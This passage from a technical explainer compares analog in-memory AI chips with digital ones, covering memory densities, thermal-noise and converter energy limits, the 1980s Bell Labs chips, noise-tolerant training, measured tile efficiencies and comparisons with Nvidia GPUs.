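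NOR flash connects each cell directly to its column, while NAND flash connects its cells in long strings, which saves space and lets manufacturers stack them in many layers. To write the IBM–Micron tile, the chip erases a whole block and then sets each cell to one of 16 levels. Only one layer of a stack multiplies at a time, so most of the stored weights are idle at any moment.

**SRAM with capacitors** stores the weights digitally and does only the arithmetic in analog form. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters that hold each other in one of two states. In *CAP-RAM* (2021), eight such cells share a capacitor of 1.2 femtofarads. If the stored bit is 1, the capacitor keeps the input voltage, and if it is 0, the circuit resets the capacitor to a voltage that represents zero. Connecting many capacitors to one wire then averages their voltages. For example, four equal capacitors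 at 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0 volts settle at 0.15 volts, a quarter of the sum. The stored bits don't drift, but they disappear when the power goes off. Le Gallo and colleagues argue that these cells are too large for a reasonably sized chip to hold more than about 10 megabytes of weights.

The table compares densities, calculated from the areas that Narayanan and colleagues list for their own tile and several other chips.

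| Memory | Process | Weights per mm², with circuits | Weights per mm², memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash | 14 nm | 5.0 million | 100 million |
| NOR flash | 40 nm | 420,000 | 840,000 |
| SRAM, digital arithmetic | 16 nm | 140,000 | 160,000 |
| Phase-change | 14 nm | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| RRAM | 65 nm | 4,000 | 60,000 |

NAND does lead, but part of its lead comes from how the chips are compared. Its area of 5 square millimetres is an estimate for only the circuits the tile needs, and the test chip is larger. The RRAM chip uses a much older process. The SRAM chip has no capacitors, and adding them would lower its density.

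SRAM's lead over phase-change memory is surprising, since *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) rates weight density as low for SRAM and high for phase-change memory and RRAM. One reason for the lead is that a phase-change cell needs a transistor large enough to supply the current that melts its material. Syed and colleagues cut the current at which melting begins from about 500 microamperes to between 50 and 90, which should allow smaller transistors, but they tested only a small array.

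Even the NAND tile is less dense than Taalas's HC1, the digital chip with one model wired into it, which fits about 9.8 million weights on each square millimetre. The NAND tile's advantage is that its owner can rewrite its weights.

### What a tile saves

An analog tile does all its multiplications at once, without moving the weights. Each of the 64 tiles on Le Gallo and colleagues' chip holds 256 × 256 weights, as many as the grid in Google's first TPU. The TPU's memory took 1.9 microseconds to deliver that many weights. The analog tile already stores them and, in its fastest mode, multiplies them by a list of inputs in 0.133 microseconds, so it is about 14 times as fast for a single list.

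With a large batch, the TPU is faster. It can apply one set of weights to 200 input lists while the next set arrives, so the batch also takes about 1.9 microseconds. The analog tile has to repeat the process for every list, which takes 27 microseconds for the whole batch. This comparison covers only one tile and one grid, and it ignores the analog tile's lower precision. Still, it suggests that analog tiles are most useful for work such as single-user decode.

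Inputs and outputs still have to move. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 256 tiles of this size, arranged 16 by 16. Each tile receives 256 inputs and produces 256 outputs, so about 131,000 numbers move for the whole layer. That is 128 times fewer than the layer's 16.8 million weights, but 16 times more than the 8,192 numbers that enter and leave the layer, because every input goes to 16 tiles and every output is the sum of 16 partial results. Burr and Tsai (2025), in *NIMA*, propose a digital unit at the edge of the tile to add up such partial results.

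Digital circuits also process the results between layers. On Le Gallo and colleagues' chip, a unit beside each tile converts the ADC's 12-bit counts to 16-bit floating point and corrects the scale. It then adds any partial sum from another tile, replaces negative results with zero where the network requires it, and rounds the result to 8 bits. In their tests, one layer's outputs also left the chip and came back before the next layer could use them.

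Keeping the signal analog between layers would avoid the conversions, but errors would then carry over from one layer to the next. Ulmann and colleagues warn of an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and area than the analog arithmetic.

An analog chip also needs a cell for every weight in the model, whereas a digital multiplier can use any weight the memory supplies. Rewriting the cells during use is a poor substitute for having enough of them. By Le Gallo and colleagues' figures, writing one tile with the maximum of 30 attempts takes more than 13 milliseconds, enough time for about 100,000 multiplications. Syed and colleagues tested their cells for a million write cycles. A chip that constantly rewrote its tiles at that pace would reach a million cycles in under four hours.

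### The Bell Labs chips

Engineers at Bell Laboratories ran into several of these problems in the 1980s. Yann LeCun, who joined their neural-network group in 1988, recounts its history in *Deep Learning Hardware: Past, Present, and Future* (LeCun, 2019). Analog neural networks were decades old by then. The Perceptron of 1957 stored its weights in motor-driven adjustable resistors.

In 1986 the Bell Labs group used an electron beam to make a 12 × 12 array of resistors 6 micrometres across, with separate rows for positive and negative weights. That is four million resistors per square millimetre, close to the density of the 2026 NAND tile, but without any of the surrounding circuits.

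The group soon stopped using resistor arrays because the weights were fixed at manufacture, and because the amplifiers, input and output circuits and signal converters would have cancelled the benefit of such small resistors. The next chip had 54 neurons, each with 54 weights of −1, 0 or +1, and added up the products in analog form. The rate at which data could enter and leave the chip limited its speed.

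Two later chips, Net32k and ANNA, kept more of the data on board. Net32k had 256 neurons with 128 three-valued weights each, and it could combine rows to make 64 neurons with 4-bit weights, an early form of bit slicing. ANNA held its weights as charge on capacitors and refreshed them from external memory through a 6-bit DAC. It could read handwritten digits about 500 times as fast as the best workstations of the time, with comparable accuracy.

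Even so, ANNA took about a millisecond to run a network with 130,000 connections, which is roughly 3% of its peak rate of four billion multiply-accumulates per second. Both chips came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and cheques, but software on ordinary digital signal processors replaced them. Within two years of ANNA, reprogrammable digital chips could run the same kind of network just as fast. LeCun concludes that the performance of the whole system matters considerably more than raw speed, and that unusual technologies are hard to bring to market.

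In 2019 LeCun doubted that analog circuits would use less power than digital ones, and thought the evidence suggested the opposite. IBM's 64-tile chip and its flash tile with Micron came later.

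## Why precision is expensive in analog circuits

An analog circuit carries each number on one wire, so it can gain precision only by reducing the noise on that wire relative to the signal, which takes energy.

### Thermal noise

Heat makes the electrons in a circuit move at random, so the voltage on a capacitor is never quite steady. The typical size of the fluctuation is:

**noise voltage = √(*kT* ÷ capacitance)**

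Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, as in the Landauer limit. At room temperature, a 1-femtofarad capacitor has about 2 millivolts of noise.

The number of effective bits is the digital precision that would give the same error as this noise. Rounding to evenly spaced values causes a typical error of the spacing divided by √12, so 2 millivolts of noise is equivalent to rounding to steps of 7 millivolts. One volt contains 142 such steps, or about 7.1 bits. Charging the capacitor from a 1-volt supply takes 1 femtojoule (fJ), a thousandth of a picojoule.

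| Capacitor, femtofarads | Noise, millivolts | Effective bits | Energy, fJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 0.06 | 12.1 | 1,024 |

Each extra bit of precision in an analog circuit requires halving the noise, which takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy. Doubling the voltage instead would also add a bit, but energy rises with the square of the voltage, so it would still quadruple. A digital multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 9 takes only about 27% more energy.

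The law hardly matters at low precision. Four effective bits need a capacitor of only about 0.013 femtofarads, far smaller than the ones designers use, so other parts of the circuit determine its energy use.

### The cost of a conversion

The most expensive of those parts is usually the analog-to-digital converter (ADC), according to *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (2024). Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, fitted a simple formula to the energy of published converters:

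**energy per conversion = 100 fJ × bits + 0.001 fJ × 4^bits**

The bits are effective bits. The first term is a fixed cost per bit, and the second is the cost of suppressing thermal noise.

| Effective bits | First term, picojoules | Second term, picojoules | Total, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
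| 14 | 1.40 | 268 | 270 |

Up to about 10 bits, extra precision takes fairly little energy. Beyond that, each extra bit takes almost four times as much energy as the last. The formula describes efficient converters, and a real one can use more energy. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (2024) finds that the minimum energy also depends on the converter's speed and manufacturing process.

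Even 0.4 picojoules per conversion would be far too much if every 4-bit multiplication needed its own conversion. A crossbar needs only one conversion to read the sum of a whole column. With 1,000 rows, the energy of that conversion is shared among 1,000 multiply-accumulates (MACs).

However, longer columns need finer readings. Suppose each cell contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sum of a 256-cell column can be anything from 0 to 256, but its standard deviation is only 8, so nearly all sums lie between 112 and 144, an eighth of the full range. With 1,024 cells, the corresponding band is 480 to 544, a sixteenth of the range. An ADC that covers the full range therefore needs one more bit to divide the longer column's band into as many steps.

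Murmann wants the ADC's noise to be no more than half the error that comes from rounding the inputs. With the range he assumes for the converter, this gives:

**effective bits needed = input bits + ½ × log₂(rows)**

For 4-bit inputs and 1,152 rows, the ADC needs 4 + 5.1 = 9.1 effective bits, and a conversion takes 1.2 picojoules. The next table gives the energy per MAC for 4-bit numbers at different column lengths. The total includes 2.7 femtojoules for the logic gates and capacitors in each cell.

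| Rows | ADC bits needed | ADC energy per MAC, fJ | Total per MAC, fJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.6 | 62 | 65 |
| 64 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 256 | 8 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 1,152 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 4,096 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 16,384 | 11 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Sharing a conversion among more rows saves a lot of energy per MAC up to about a thousand rows and very little after that. Quadrupling the number of rows that share the conversion also quadruples the thermal-noise part of its energy. That part therefore stays at 0.001 fJ × 4^(input bits) per MAC however long the column is, which is 0.26 fJ for 4-bit inputs and 66 fJ for 8-bit inputs.

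### Where digital becomes cheaper

Murmann's main result is an energy of 3.8 fJ per MAC for 4-bit numbers and 1,152 rows. A MAC counts as two operations, so this is 1.9 fJ per operation, or 526 TOPS/W. That is about 5.5 times the efficiency of Nvidia's small 4-bit test chip, although Murmann calculated the figure for an array, while Nvidia measured its own.

Murmann's calculation assumes a 28 nm process and half-femtofarad capacitors, with only a tenth of the inputs switching at each step. He considers that fraction typical of the image-recognition networks he had in mind. If half the inputs switched, the total would rise to about 15 fJ. He leaves out the rounding of the weights because training can compensate for it.

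Murmann cites 75 fJ for a digital 16-bit MAC on a 28 nm process. The table compares his analog formula with this figure, scaled down in proportion to the square of the number of bits.

| Bits | Analog MAC, fJ | Digital MAC, arithmetic only, fJ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 78 | 19 |
| 10 | 1,070 | 29 |

Analog has almost no energy advantage over digital in arithmetic alone at any precision, and above 6 bits it uses far more energy. The argument for analog depends on the energy that digital chips spend on memory access. A digital processing unit must read and write small buffers for every MAC, which Murmann says makes it hard to get below 150 to 200 fJ at 8 bits. Compared with that figure, analog would use less energy up to almost 9 bits. But the analog figure leaves out the energy of fetching the inputs, so a fair comparison would put the crossover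 at a lower precision.

Murmann concludes that analog circuits have difficulty competing with digital ones above 6 or 7 bits. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, put the practical limit at 8 bits. For one-bit networks, Murmann found that digital chips used almost as little energy as analog chips, which used roughly 4 fJ per MAC. The useful range for analog is therefore narrow, but it includes the 4-bit formats that language models now use.

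### Why a whole accelerator does worse

An array reaches 3.8 fJ per MAC only if the neural network fills its columns. Some image networks use filters with only nine weights. By the same formula, a column that adds nine products needs 65 fJ per MAC, 17 times as much as a full column. Some resistive-memory chips switch on only nine rows at a time to keep the circuit simple, with the same loss of efficiency.

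If a layer is too large for one array, the chip has to divide it among several arrays and convert each partial sum, or else reload the weights. Murmann cites a 64 × 64 array whose efficiency fell by a factor of about 4.5 when its designers counted the energy of the external buffers. Skipping zeros, a useful saving in digital chips, is also harder when a whole column works at once.

Resistive cells also use energy that the capacitor calculation doesn't include, because current flows through them the whole time they are being read. In Murmann's example, half a volt across 10,000 ohms for 10 nanoseconds uses 250 fJ, more than a complete digital MAC at 8 bits. A resistance 100 times as high would cut this to 2.5 fJ, but cells with high resistance tend to vary more.

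Murmann thinks an advantage of 5 to 10 times in a realistic setting is possible only if designers deal with all of these problems together. Most of the analog chips he reviewed ran only part of the network, and their designers ran the rest in software.

Language models add another difficulty because a few of their inputs are very large. An ADC with a range wide enough for these outliers must also resolve very small differences among the ordinary values. Rojkov and colleagues modelled this by making 1% of the inputs outliers, up to 50 times the size of the ordinary range.

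One remedy borrows from floating-point numbers, which consist of a short string of digits and a power of two. Each cell multiplies only the digits in analog form, then uses a second set of capacitors to scale its contribution by the power of two. Digital logic keeps track of the overall scale. In simulations, this reduced the precision required of the analog-to-digital converter by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than 6 bits for inputs with outliers. By Murmann's formula, reducing a conversion from 16 bits to 10 would cut its energy use by a factor of about 2,000.

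The total saving can be much smaller because the extra logic also uses energy. Rojkov and colleagues haven't built their circuit, but they calculate that with 4-bit floating-point inputs it would use 23% less energy per operation than a conventional analog array.

### Dally's objection

Dally rejected analog computing in February 2018 at SysML, a conference on machine-learning systems. De Maesschalck (2018), in *NVIDIA disses alternative architectures at machine learning event*, reports that he also dismissed computing inside memory. Dally had simulated analog circuits and found that matching the components accurately enough was a problem, though not the main one. His larger concern was speed, according to New Electronics' *Mixed signals for machine learning*. Transistors leak a little current even when idle, and an analog calculation that takes 10 microseconds gives them a long time to leak.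 With leakage included, he said, "it's actually way higher energy to do it in analogue."

He added that digital arithmetic at 2 or 3 bits already uses so little energy that leakage dominates there too, and a digital chip can switch off the parts it isn't using.

Part of this objection is weaker now. The tiles on IBM's 64-tile chip are 75 times faster than the circuits Dally described, which leaves much less time for leakage. Matching is also manageable in capacitor arrays. Murmann reports that even capacitors smaller than a femtofarad vary by only about 1%. These errors partly cancel in a long sum, so a column of one-bit products would need more than 10,000 rows before the errors typically added up to one unit. Dally's point that digital arithmetic uses little energy still holds, and Murmann's figures support it.

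Analog designers mostly answer that the saving doesn't come from arithmetic. Naresh Shanbhag of the University of Illinois told New Electronics that digital designs waste energy by turning the charge in each memory cell into a clean 0 or 1. His group's chips compute with the charge directly and accept the noise. In the same article, Murmann favoured a more limited role for analog, in hybrids that use analog parts only where they are more efficient. An example is a circuit that detects a face and then wakes a larger digital processor. His group designed one analog front end for cameras to cut the data passed to the next stage 20-fold.

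Dally softened his position in 2019, saying that Nvidia was experimenting with analog computation but wasn't sure how it would fit into future chips, according to MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019). An abstract for one of his talks, published by the industry association SEMI (2022), still lists analog computation among the directions to explore.

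Dally's current view is harder to establish. At his 2026 lecture in Singapore, the moderator remarked that Dally hadn't discussed analog and later asked whether emerging technology would play a role. Dally replied that Nvidia always tries to use its manufacturers' best processes but expects diminishing returns from them. According to a summary published with the transcript in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he dismissed non-silicon computing as not yet competitive. That wouldn't rule out analog chips, since most of them are silicon.

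### Errors in the cells and wires

Errors in the stored weights limit precision even when the ADC is accurate. A resistive cell's conductance is slightly off target when written and drifts afterwards, and its current fluctuates from one reading to the next. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated phase-change and resistive memory with these errors. One day after programming, the simulated weights had an effective precision of about 4 bits.

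Bit slicing, which splits a weight between cells, doesn't remove the noise, because the chip multiplies the reading from the upper slice, and any error in it, by 16.

A few large weights increase the relative error in all the others. Suppose the largest weight in an array is 1, stored as 50 microsiemens, and a typical weight is 0.05, stored as 2.5 microsiemens. An error of 1 microsiemens changes the large weight by 2% and the typical one by 40%.

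A chip can partly correct for drift. If every cell in an array loses 5% of its conductance, the chip can multiply the outputs by 1 ÷ 0.95. But cells also drift at different rates, and a single correction factor can't fix that.

Temperature has little effect on thermal noise. Warming a chip from 27 to 87 °C raises the noise voltage by about a tenth, which reduces precision by 0.13 bits. The larger problem is that the weights may change with temperature. Murmann describes getting consistent readings across operating conditions as a significant difficulty for resistive memory, whereas capacitor arrays are fairly robust to temperature.

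Voltage loss along the wires limits the length of a column. Current builds up along the wire as each cell adds to it, and the wire's resistance uses up some of the voltage. If 256 cells each pass 1 microampere, with 1 ohm of wire between neighbours, the cell farthest from the ADC loses about 33 millivolts, a sixth of a 0.2-volt input. Doubling the number of cells would quadruple the loss. Designers therefore have to balance the saving from sharing an ADC among many rows against the error from a long wire. Cells with higher resistance would reduce this loss as well as energy use, but they tend to be less uniform.

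### Training with simulated noise

A neural network can learn to tolerate these errors. Hardware-aware training adds random errors like those of the analog chip whenever an example runs through the network. Weights that work only at one exact value then produce bad results, so training moves the network towards weights that still work when slightly wrong.

In *Analog Foundation Models*, IBM researchers Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) applied this to two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They report that under analog noise the adapted models perform about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. The retrained models also work better on low-precision digital chips, which compete with analog ones.

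The method takes a lot of compute because the models had to train on billions more tokens. Another approach needs less compute because it leaves the weights in the analog cells unchanged and trains low-rank adapters to compensate for the errors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) proposes this approach, which also lets one analog chip switch tasks without rewriting its cells. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also avoids retraining the full model.

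### Correction without retraining

Karfakis and Gupta do without training altogether. They change how the array represents a layer, while keeping the layer's exact mathematical result the same.

One change is to remove the constant part of each input. If an input always lies between 9 and 11, the chip subtracts 10 and sends only the remainder, between −1 and 1, through the analog array. The 10 always contributes the same amount to the result, so the developers can calculate that amount in advance and the digital circuits add it afterwards.

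The other change is to mix neighbouring values so that no single one is very large. Suppose four columns would produce the outputs 8, 1, 0 and −1. The ADCs would need a range that reaches 8, although three of the outputs are close to zero. Instead, the developers store mixed weights, so that each column produces half the sum of all four outputs, with the sign of one of them reversed:

| Column | Calculation | Result |
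|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8 + 1 + 0 − (−1)) ÷ 2 | 5 |
| 2 | (8 + 1 − 0 + (−1)) ÷ 2 | 4 |
| 3 | (8 − 1 + 0 + (−1)) ÷ 2 | 3 |
| 4 | (−8 + 1 + 0 + (−1)) ÷ 2 | −4 |

The largest value is now 5, so the same number of ADC levels can be closer together. Applying the same mixture again, which takes only additions, subtractions and a halving, restores 8, 1, 0 and −1. Mixing also reduces the largest weights, so an error in a cell's conductance corresponds to a smaller error in the weight. Karfakis and Gupta mix the inputs as well, but only within each array, because spreading a large input across several arrays would require a wider range in all their ADCs.

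In simulations with resistive memory and 6-bit ADCs, the correction raised the score of Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, from 27.0% to 72.2% on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests. The uncorrected score was close to guessing, and the model scored 74.4% without analog errors. The correction also raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16, an image classifier, from 37.4% to 82.9%, within 2 points of its normal accuracy.

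The next table compares the method with published results for networks trained with noise. The two language models are the ones IBM adapted.

| Network | Simulated conditions | Unmodified | Trained with noise | Corrected without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | Phase-change memory | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 (images) | Resistive memory | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | IBM's noise level | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
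| Llama-3.2-1B | IBM's noise level | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Larger language models recovered better. With 6- or 8-bit ADCs, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B came within 4 points of their normal accuracy, while the smallest models remained further below theirs. Using 4-bit ADCs lowered the language models' accuracy by another 3 points on average. Over five days without rewriting the cells, image networks lost at most 1.7 points, though the small language model Qwen3-1.7B lost more.

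The correction adds less than 1% to the number of operations. However, parts of the model remain digital, including the input and output layers and the attention step, which compares each token with earlier ones. The method also isn't designed to correct for temperature or for voltage loss along the wires.

If real chips behave like the simulations, they could save considerable conversion energy. The simulated arrays have 512 rows and 8-bit inputs, for which Murmann's rule requires 12.5 effective bits. Conversion at that precision would use 68 fJ per MAC, compared with 1.2 fJ for the 6-bit ADCs that were enough for Phi-4. The true saving would be smaller, because Karfakis and Gupta fit the ADC's range to the actual outputs, whereas Murmann's converter has a fixed, wide range. A narrower range makes each of the 6-bit steps smaller in volts, so the circuit's noise has to be lower.

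## What analog in-memory chips have measured

Murmann's formula gives an analog array 526 TOPS/W with 4-bit numbers but only about 26 with 8-bit numbers. Narayanan and colleagues compare five analog chips that take 8-bit inputs. The chips' tiles have measured efficiencies between 4 and 21 TOPS/W, broadly in line with the formula's 8-bit figure.

### The IBM–Micron flash chip

The newest of the five is the flash chip that IBM and Micron presented in November 2026. It consists of two pieces of silicon joined face to face. One is a NAND flash memory, and the other, made on a 14 nm process, contains the input drivers and ADCs. Copper pads a few micrometres wide carry signals between them. Writing flash cells takes high voltages that could damage the 14 nm circuits, so the chip disconnects these signals while it sets the weights.

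The memory has four arrays of cells, each stacked in many layers. Each layer holds a table of 512 × 256 weights. With 48 layers in use per array, the chip holds 4 × 48 × 512 × 256 = 25.2 million weights. (Narayanan and colleagues write this as 24M, with M meaning 1,024 × 1,024.) Only one layer of each array works at a time, and each multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds, so a pass through all the weights takes at least 48 × 360 nanoseconds, or about 17 microseconds.

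The researchers measured the error by running multiplications with known answers. The results were more accurate than a calculation with 8-bit inputs and 3-bit weights would be, but less accurate than one with 4-bit weights. The weights therefore have between 3 and 4 effective bits, slightly fewer than the 4 bits the chip writes to each cell. In this test, half of the weights and 90% of the inputs were zero. Data with fewer zeros would send more current down each column and might increase the error.

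Faster multiplications are less precise because the ADCs have less charge to count. When a multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds, the error matches that of 3-bit weights, and the efficiency is 4.2 TOPS/W. The four arrays together perform 2.9 trillion operations per second, which implies a power draw of about 0.7 watts.

The team also loaded the chip with an image classifier of 11 million weights. The chip did the matrix multiplications and software did everything else. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the chip classified 95.96% correctly, compared with 96.39% for software alone. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it classified 76.57% correctly, compared with 79.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.43 points in the first test and 3.23 in the second, while the number of mistakes rose by 12% and 16%. The increases in mistakes are more alike because software alone also makes far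 more mistakes with a hundred classes.

### Five analog chips and a digital one

Narayanan and colleagues collected the figures in the next table. The error is the typical deviation from the correct output, as a share of the largest output. It depends on the test data, so small differences mean little. The NOR flash chip comes from Mythic, an American start-up.

| Chip | Process | Weights | Time per multiplication | Error | TOPS/W per tile |
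|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash, IBM–Micron, 2026 | 14 nm | 25 million | 360 ns | 4.1% | 4.2 |
| Phase-change, IBM, 34 tiles, 2023 | 14 nm | 8.9 million | 256 ns | 7.4% | 20 |
| Phase-change, IBM, 64 tiles, 2023 | 14 nm | 4.2 million | 133 ns | 2.7% | 9.8 |
| Resistive memory, 2025 | 65 nm | 66,000 | 576 ns | about 7% | 20.7 |
| NOR flash, Mythic, 2022 | 40 nm | 80 million | 9,600 ns | not given | 5.2 |
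| SRAM, fully digital, 2026 | 16 nm | 131,000 | 1.3 ns | 8-bit arithmetic | 62.8 |

The IBM–Micron chip has the lowest efficiency in the table, but it fits many weights into a small area. Narayanan and colleagues expect a later version to drop circuits that only a prototype needs, such as those for extra calibration and unused operating modes.

The table overstates the efficiency of the 64-tile phase-change chip. Its 9.8 TOPS/W comes from a fast mode that handles all four combinations of positive and negative values at once. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their experiments in a more precise mode, which handles the combinations one after another and reaches 2.48 TOPS/W. In that mode, the chip classified 92.81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.67% in software.

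The 34-tile chip has a similar problem with its accuracy. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) spread a speech recogniser with 45 million weights over five of these chips. Software got 7.45% of the words wrong, and the chips got 9.26%. Narayanan and colleagues list the loss as 0.9%, but they measure it from 8.38%, the highest error rate that the benchmark counts as equivalent to software. Measured from the software's actual error rate, the loss is 1.81 percentage points, or about a quarter more mistakes.

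Ambrogio and colleagues reached an error rate of 9.26% by spreading the weights of the most sensitive layer over more rows, without retraining the network for analog noise. The signal grows in proportion to the number of rows, but independent errors grow only with its square root, so the relative error falls. Without this step the error rate was 9.48%, and it rose to 9.89% after a week without rewriting the cells.

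The SRAM circuit in the last row is fully digital, with ordinary logic next to the memory cells. It is 15 times as efficient as the flash tile and more precise. (Its designers advertise 444 TOPS/W, presumably for much shorter numbers, since the circuit can work with anything from 1 to 8 bits.)

However, the 62.8 TOPS/W excludes the energy for loading new weights, and the digital circuit would have to fill its memory 192 times to process as many weights as the flash chip holds. By Ma and Patterson's figures, fetching an 8-bit weight from HBM4 takes about 24 picojoules, while the multiply-accumulate takes 0.03. If the circuit used each weight once per load, its efficiency would fall to about 0.08 TOPS/W. It would need to use each weight about 55 times per load to match the flash tile. The digital circuit is clearly better for a small network that fits in its memory.

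### From one tile to a complete system

A tile is only part of a working machine, and the rest of the machine lowers its efficiency. The speech recogniser shows by how much:

| What the figure covers | TOPS/W |
|---|---|
| Analog tile at its peak | 20.0 |
| Best of the five chips | 12.4 |
| Complete system, with estimated digital circuits | 6.9 |

Ambrogio and colleagues attribute the drop to moving data, unused tiles and inefficient digital computing. The least efficient of the five chips stored weights in only 13 of its 34 tiles, but had to keep other tiles switched on to pass data along. Halving the length of the input pulses raised the best chip's efficiency from 12.4 to 15.4 TOPS/W, but added another 1% in word errors.

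The system figure is partly an estimate because the chips contain no digital processors. A host computer did the digital steps, and the researchers simulated the circuits that would replace it. These circuits add little to the total, since the tiles do 325 operations for every one done digitally.

The researchers estimate that the complete system would be 14 times as efficient as the best MLPerf entry for this task. An earlier simulation of a similar design had predicted 40 to 140 times the efficiency of leading GPUs.

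One smaller network ran entirely on a single chip. It recognised spoken keywords with 86.14% accuracy, compared with 86.75% in software, and took 2.4 microseconds for each stretch of audio.

IBM's 64-tile chip has its own digital circuits, so Le Gallo and colleagues could measure complete layers. A layer of their image classifier used 1.51 microjoules per input. The largest layer in that network has 2,016 × 224 weights and needs 0.9 million operations per input, so the efficiency was at most 0.6 TOPS/W. One step of an image-captioning network used 5.24 microjoules. Even if that step used all 4.1 million weights, its efficiency was at most 1.6 TOPS/W. By comparison, the multiplications alone reach 2.48 TOPS/W in the precise mode.

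### Amdahl's law

A rule named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl gives the overall gain when only part of a job improves:

**overall gain = 1 ÷ (unimproved share + improved share ÷ gain in that part)**

Mythic (2025) says that matrix multiplication makes up 95% of the arithmetic in AI and that its analog chips are 100 times as efficient as GPUs. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, of which matrix multiplication takes 95. A hundredfold speed-up cuts the 95 seconds to 0.95, but the other 5 seconds remain, so the job takes 5.95 seconds and is 16.8 times as fast. If the multiplications took no time, the job would be only 20 times as fast.

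| Share of the job that improves | Overall gain if that share improves 100-fold | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

The same formula works for energy. It uses the accelerated part's share of the total time or energy, which can differ a lot from its share of the arithmetic. On IBM's 64-tile chip, the image-classifier layer took 1.52 microseconds. A multiplication in the precise mode takes about 0.52 microseconds, so the other steps took about two-thirds of the time, and even an instantaneous multiplication would have made the layer only 1.5 times as fast. Le Gallo and colleagues propose shortening the other steps by using integers instead of 16-bit floating point in the digital circuits, which would let the chip process more outputs in parallel.

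The speech recogniser's energy figures give a similar result. At 6.9 TOPS/W, the system uses 0.144 picojoules per operation, including 0.05 for the tile at its peak efficiency. If the tile used no energy, the system would reach about 10.6 TOPS/W, again a 1.5-fold gain.

### Comparison with GPUs

A GPU's efficiency in the same units is its peak rate without sparsity divided by its maximum power. The H100 peaks at 2,000 TOPS at 8 bits and draws up to 700 watts, which gives 2.9 TOPS/W. The B200 reaches 4.5 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 9 at 4 bits. Nvidia's newer Rubin does 50,000 TOPS at 4 bits, so it would beat 9 TOPS/W unless it drew more than 5.5 kilowatts.

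Dally (2023) gives the H100 a higher figure of 9 TOPS/W in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*. But the same slide lists a power of 700 watts and a peak 8-bit rate of 4,000 TOPS with sparsity, which works out to only 5.7 TOPS/W.

By this measure, the IBM–Micron tile is about 1.5 times as efficient as an H100 and less than half as efficient as a B200 using 4-bit numbers. The most efficient analog tiles in the earlier table are a little over twice as efficient as the B200.

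Even this comparison favours the analog tiles in some ways. The GPU's power figure includes its memory, control circuits and links to other chips, while a tile's includes only the tile. Nvidia's small digital test chip, measured on the same terms as the tiles, reaches 95.6 TOPS/W under favourable conditions, more than 20 times the efficiency of the flash tile. The GPU is also more precise, because its 4-bit weights stay exactly as stored, whereas the flash cells lose part of their 4 bits to noise.

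In other respects the comparison is unfair to analog. The B200 is made on a 4 nm process and the IBM–Micron logic on a 14 nm one. According to *Defying Moore*, moving from 12 nm to 5 nm cuts power to 43% of its previous level. A similar cut would raise the flash tile from 4.2 to about 10 TOPS/W, although analog circuits would probably gain less than digital ones because thermal noise doesn't shrink with the transistors. GPUs also run well below their peak rates in practice.

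The largest energy difference comes from memory traffic. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a GPU in single-user decode uses about 14 picojoules to read a 4.5-bit weight from HBM4 for one multiply-accumulate. The flash tile uses 0.48 picojoules for the entire multiply-accumulate, about 29 times less.

This advantage shrinks as more users share each reading of the weights. The B200's arithmetic takes about 0.22 picojoules per multiply-accumulate at its peak rate. Its total, including memory, falls below the analog tile's 0.48 picojoules once about 54 tokens share each reading. The real crossover would come at fewer tokens, because the analog figure leaves out the energy used by everything around the tile.

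The flash chip is also slow for its size, at 0.58 TOPS per square millimetre, or about a tenth of the figure for the B200's two dies at 4 bits. For work that many users can share, a company would therefore need much more analog silicon than digital, and the savings on electricity might not cover the extra cost.

### What companies claim and what they have delivered

Mythic has the longest public record among these start-ups. According to ITPro's *Mythic launches power-sipping AI chip*, in 2021 it advertised its M1076 chip as doing 25 TOPS at 3 watts, which would be 8.3 TOPS/W. A card with 16 of the chips offered 400 TOPS at 75 watts, or 5.3 TOPS/W, which is close to the 5.2 in the comparison table.

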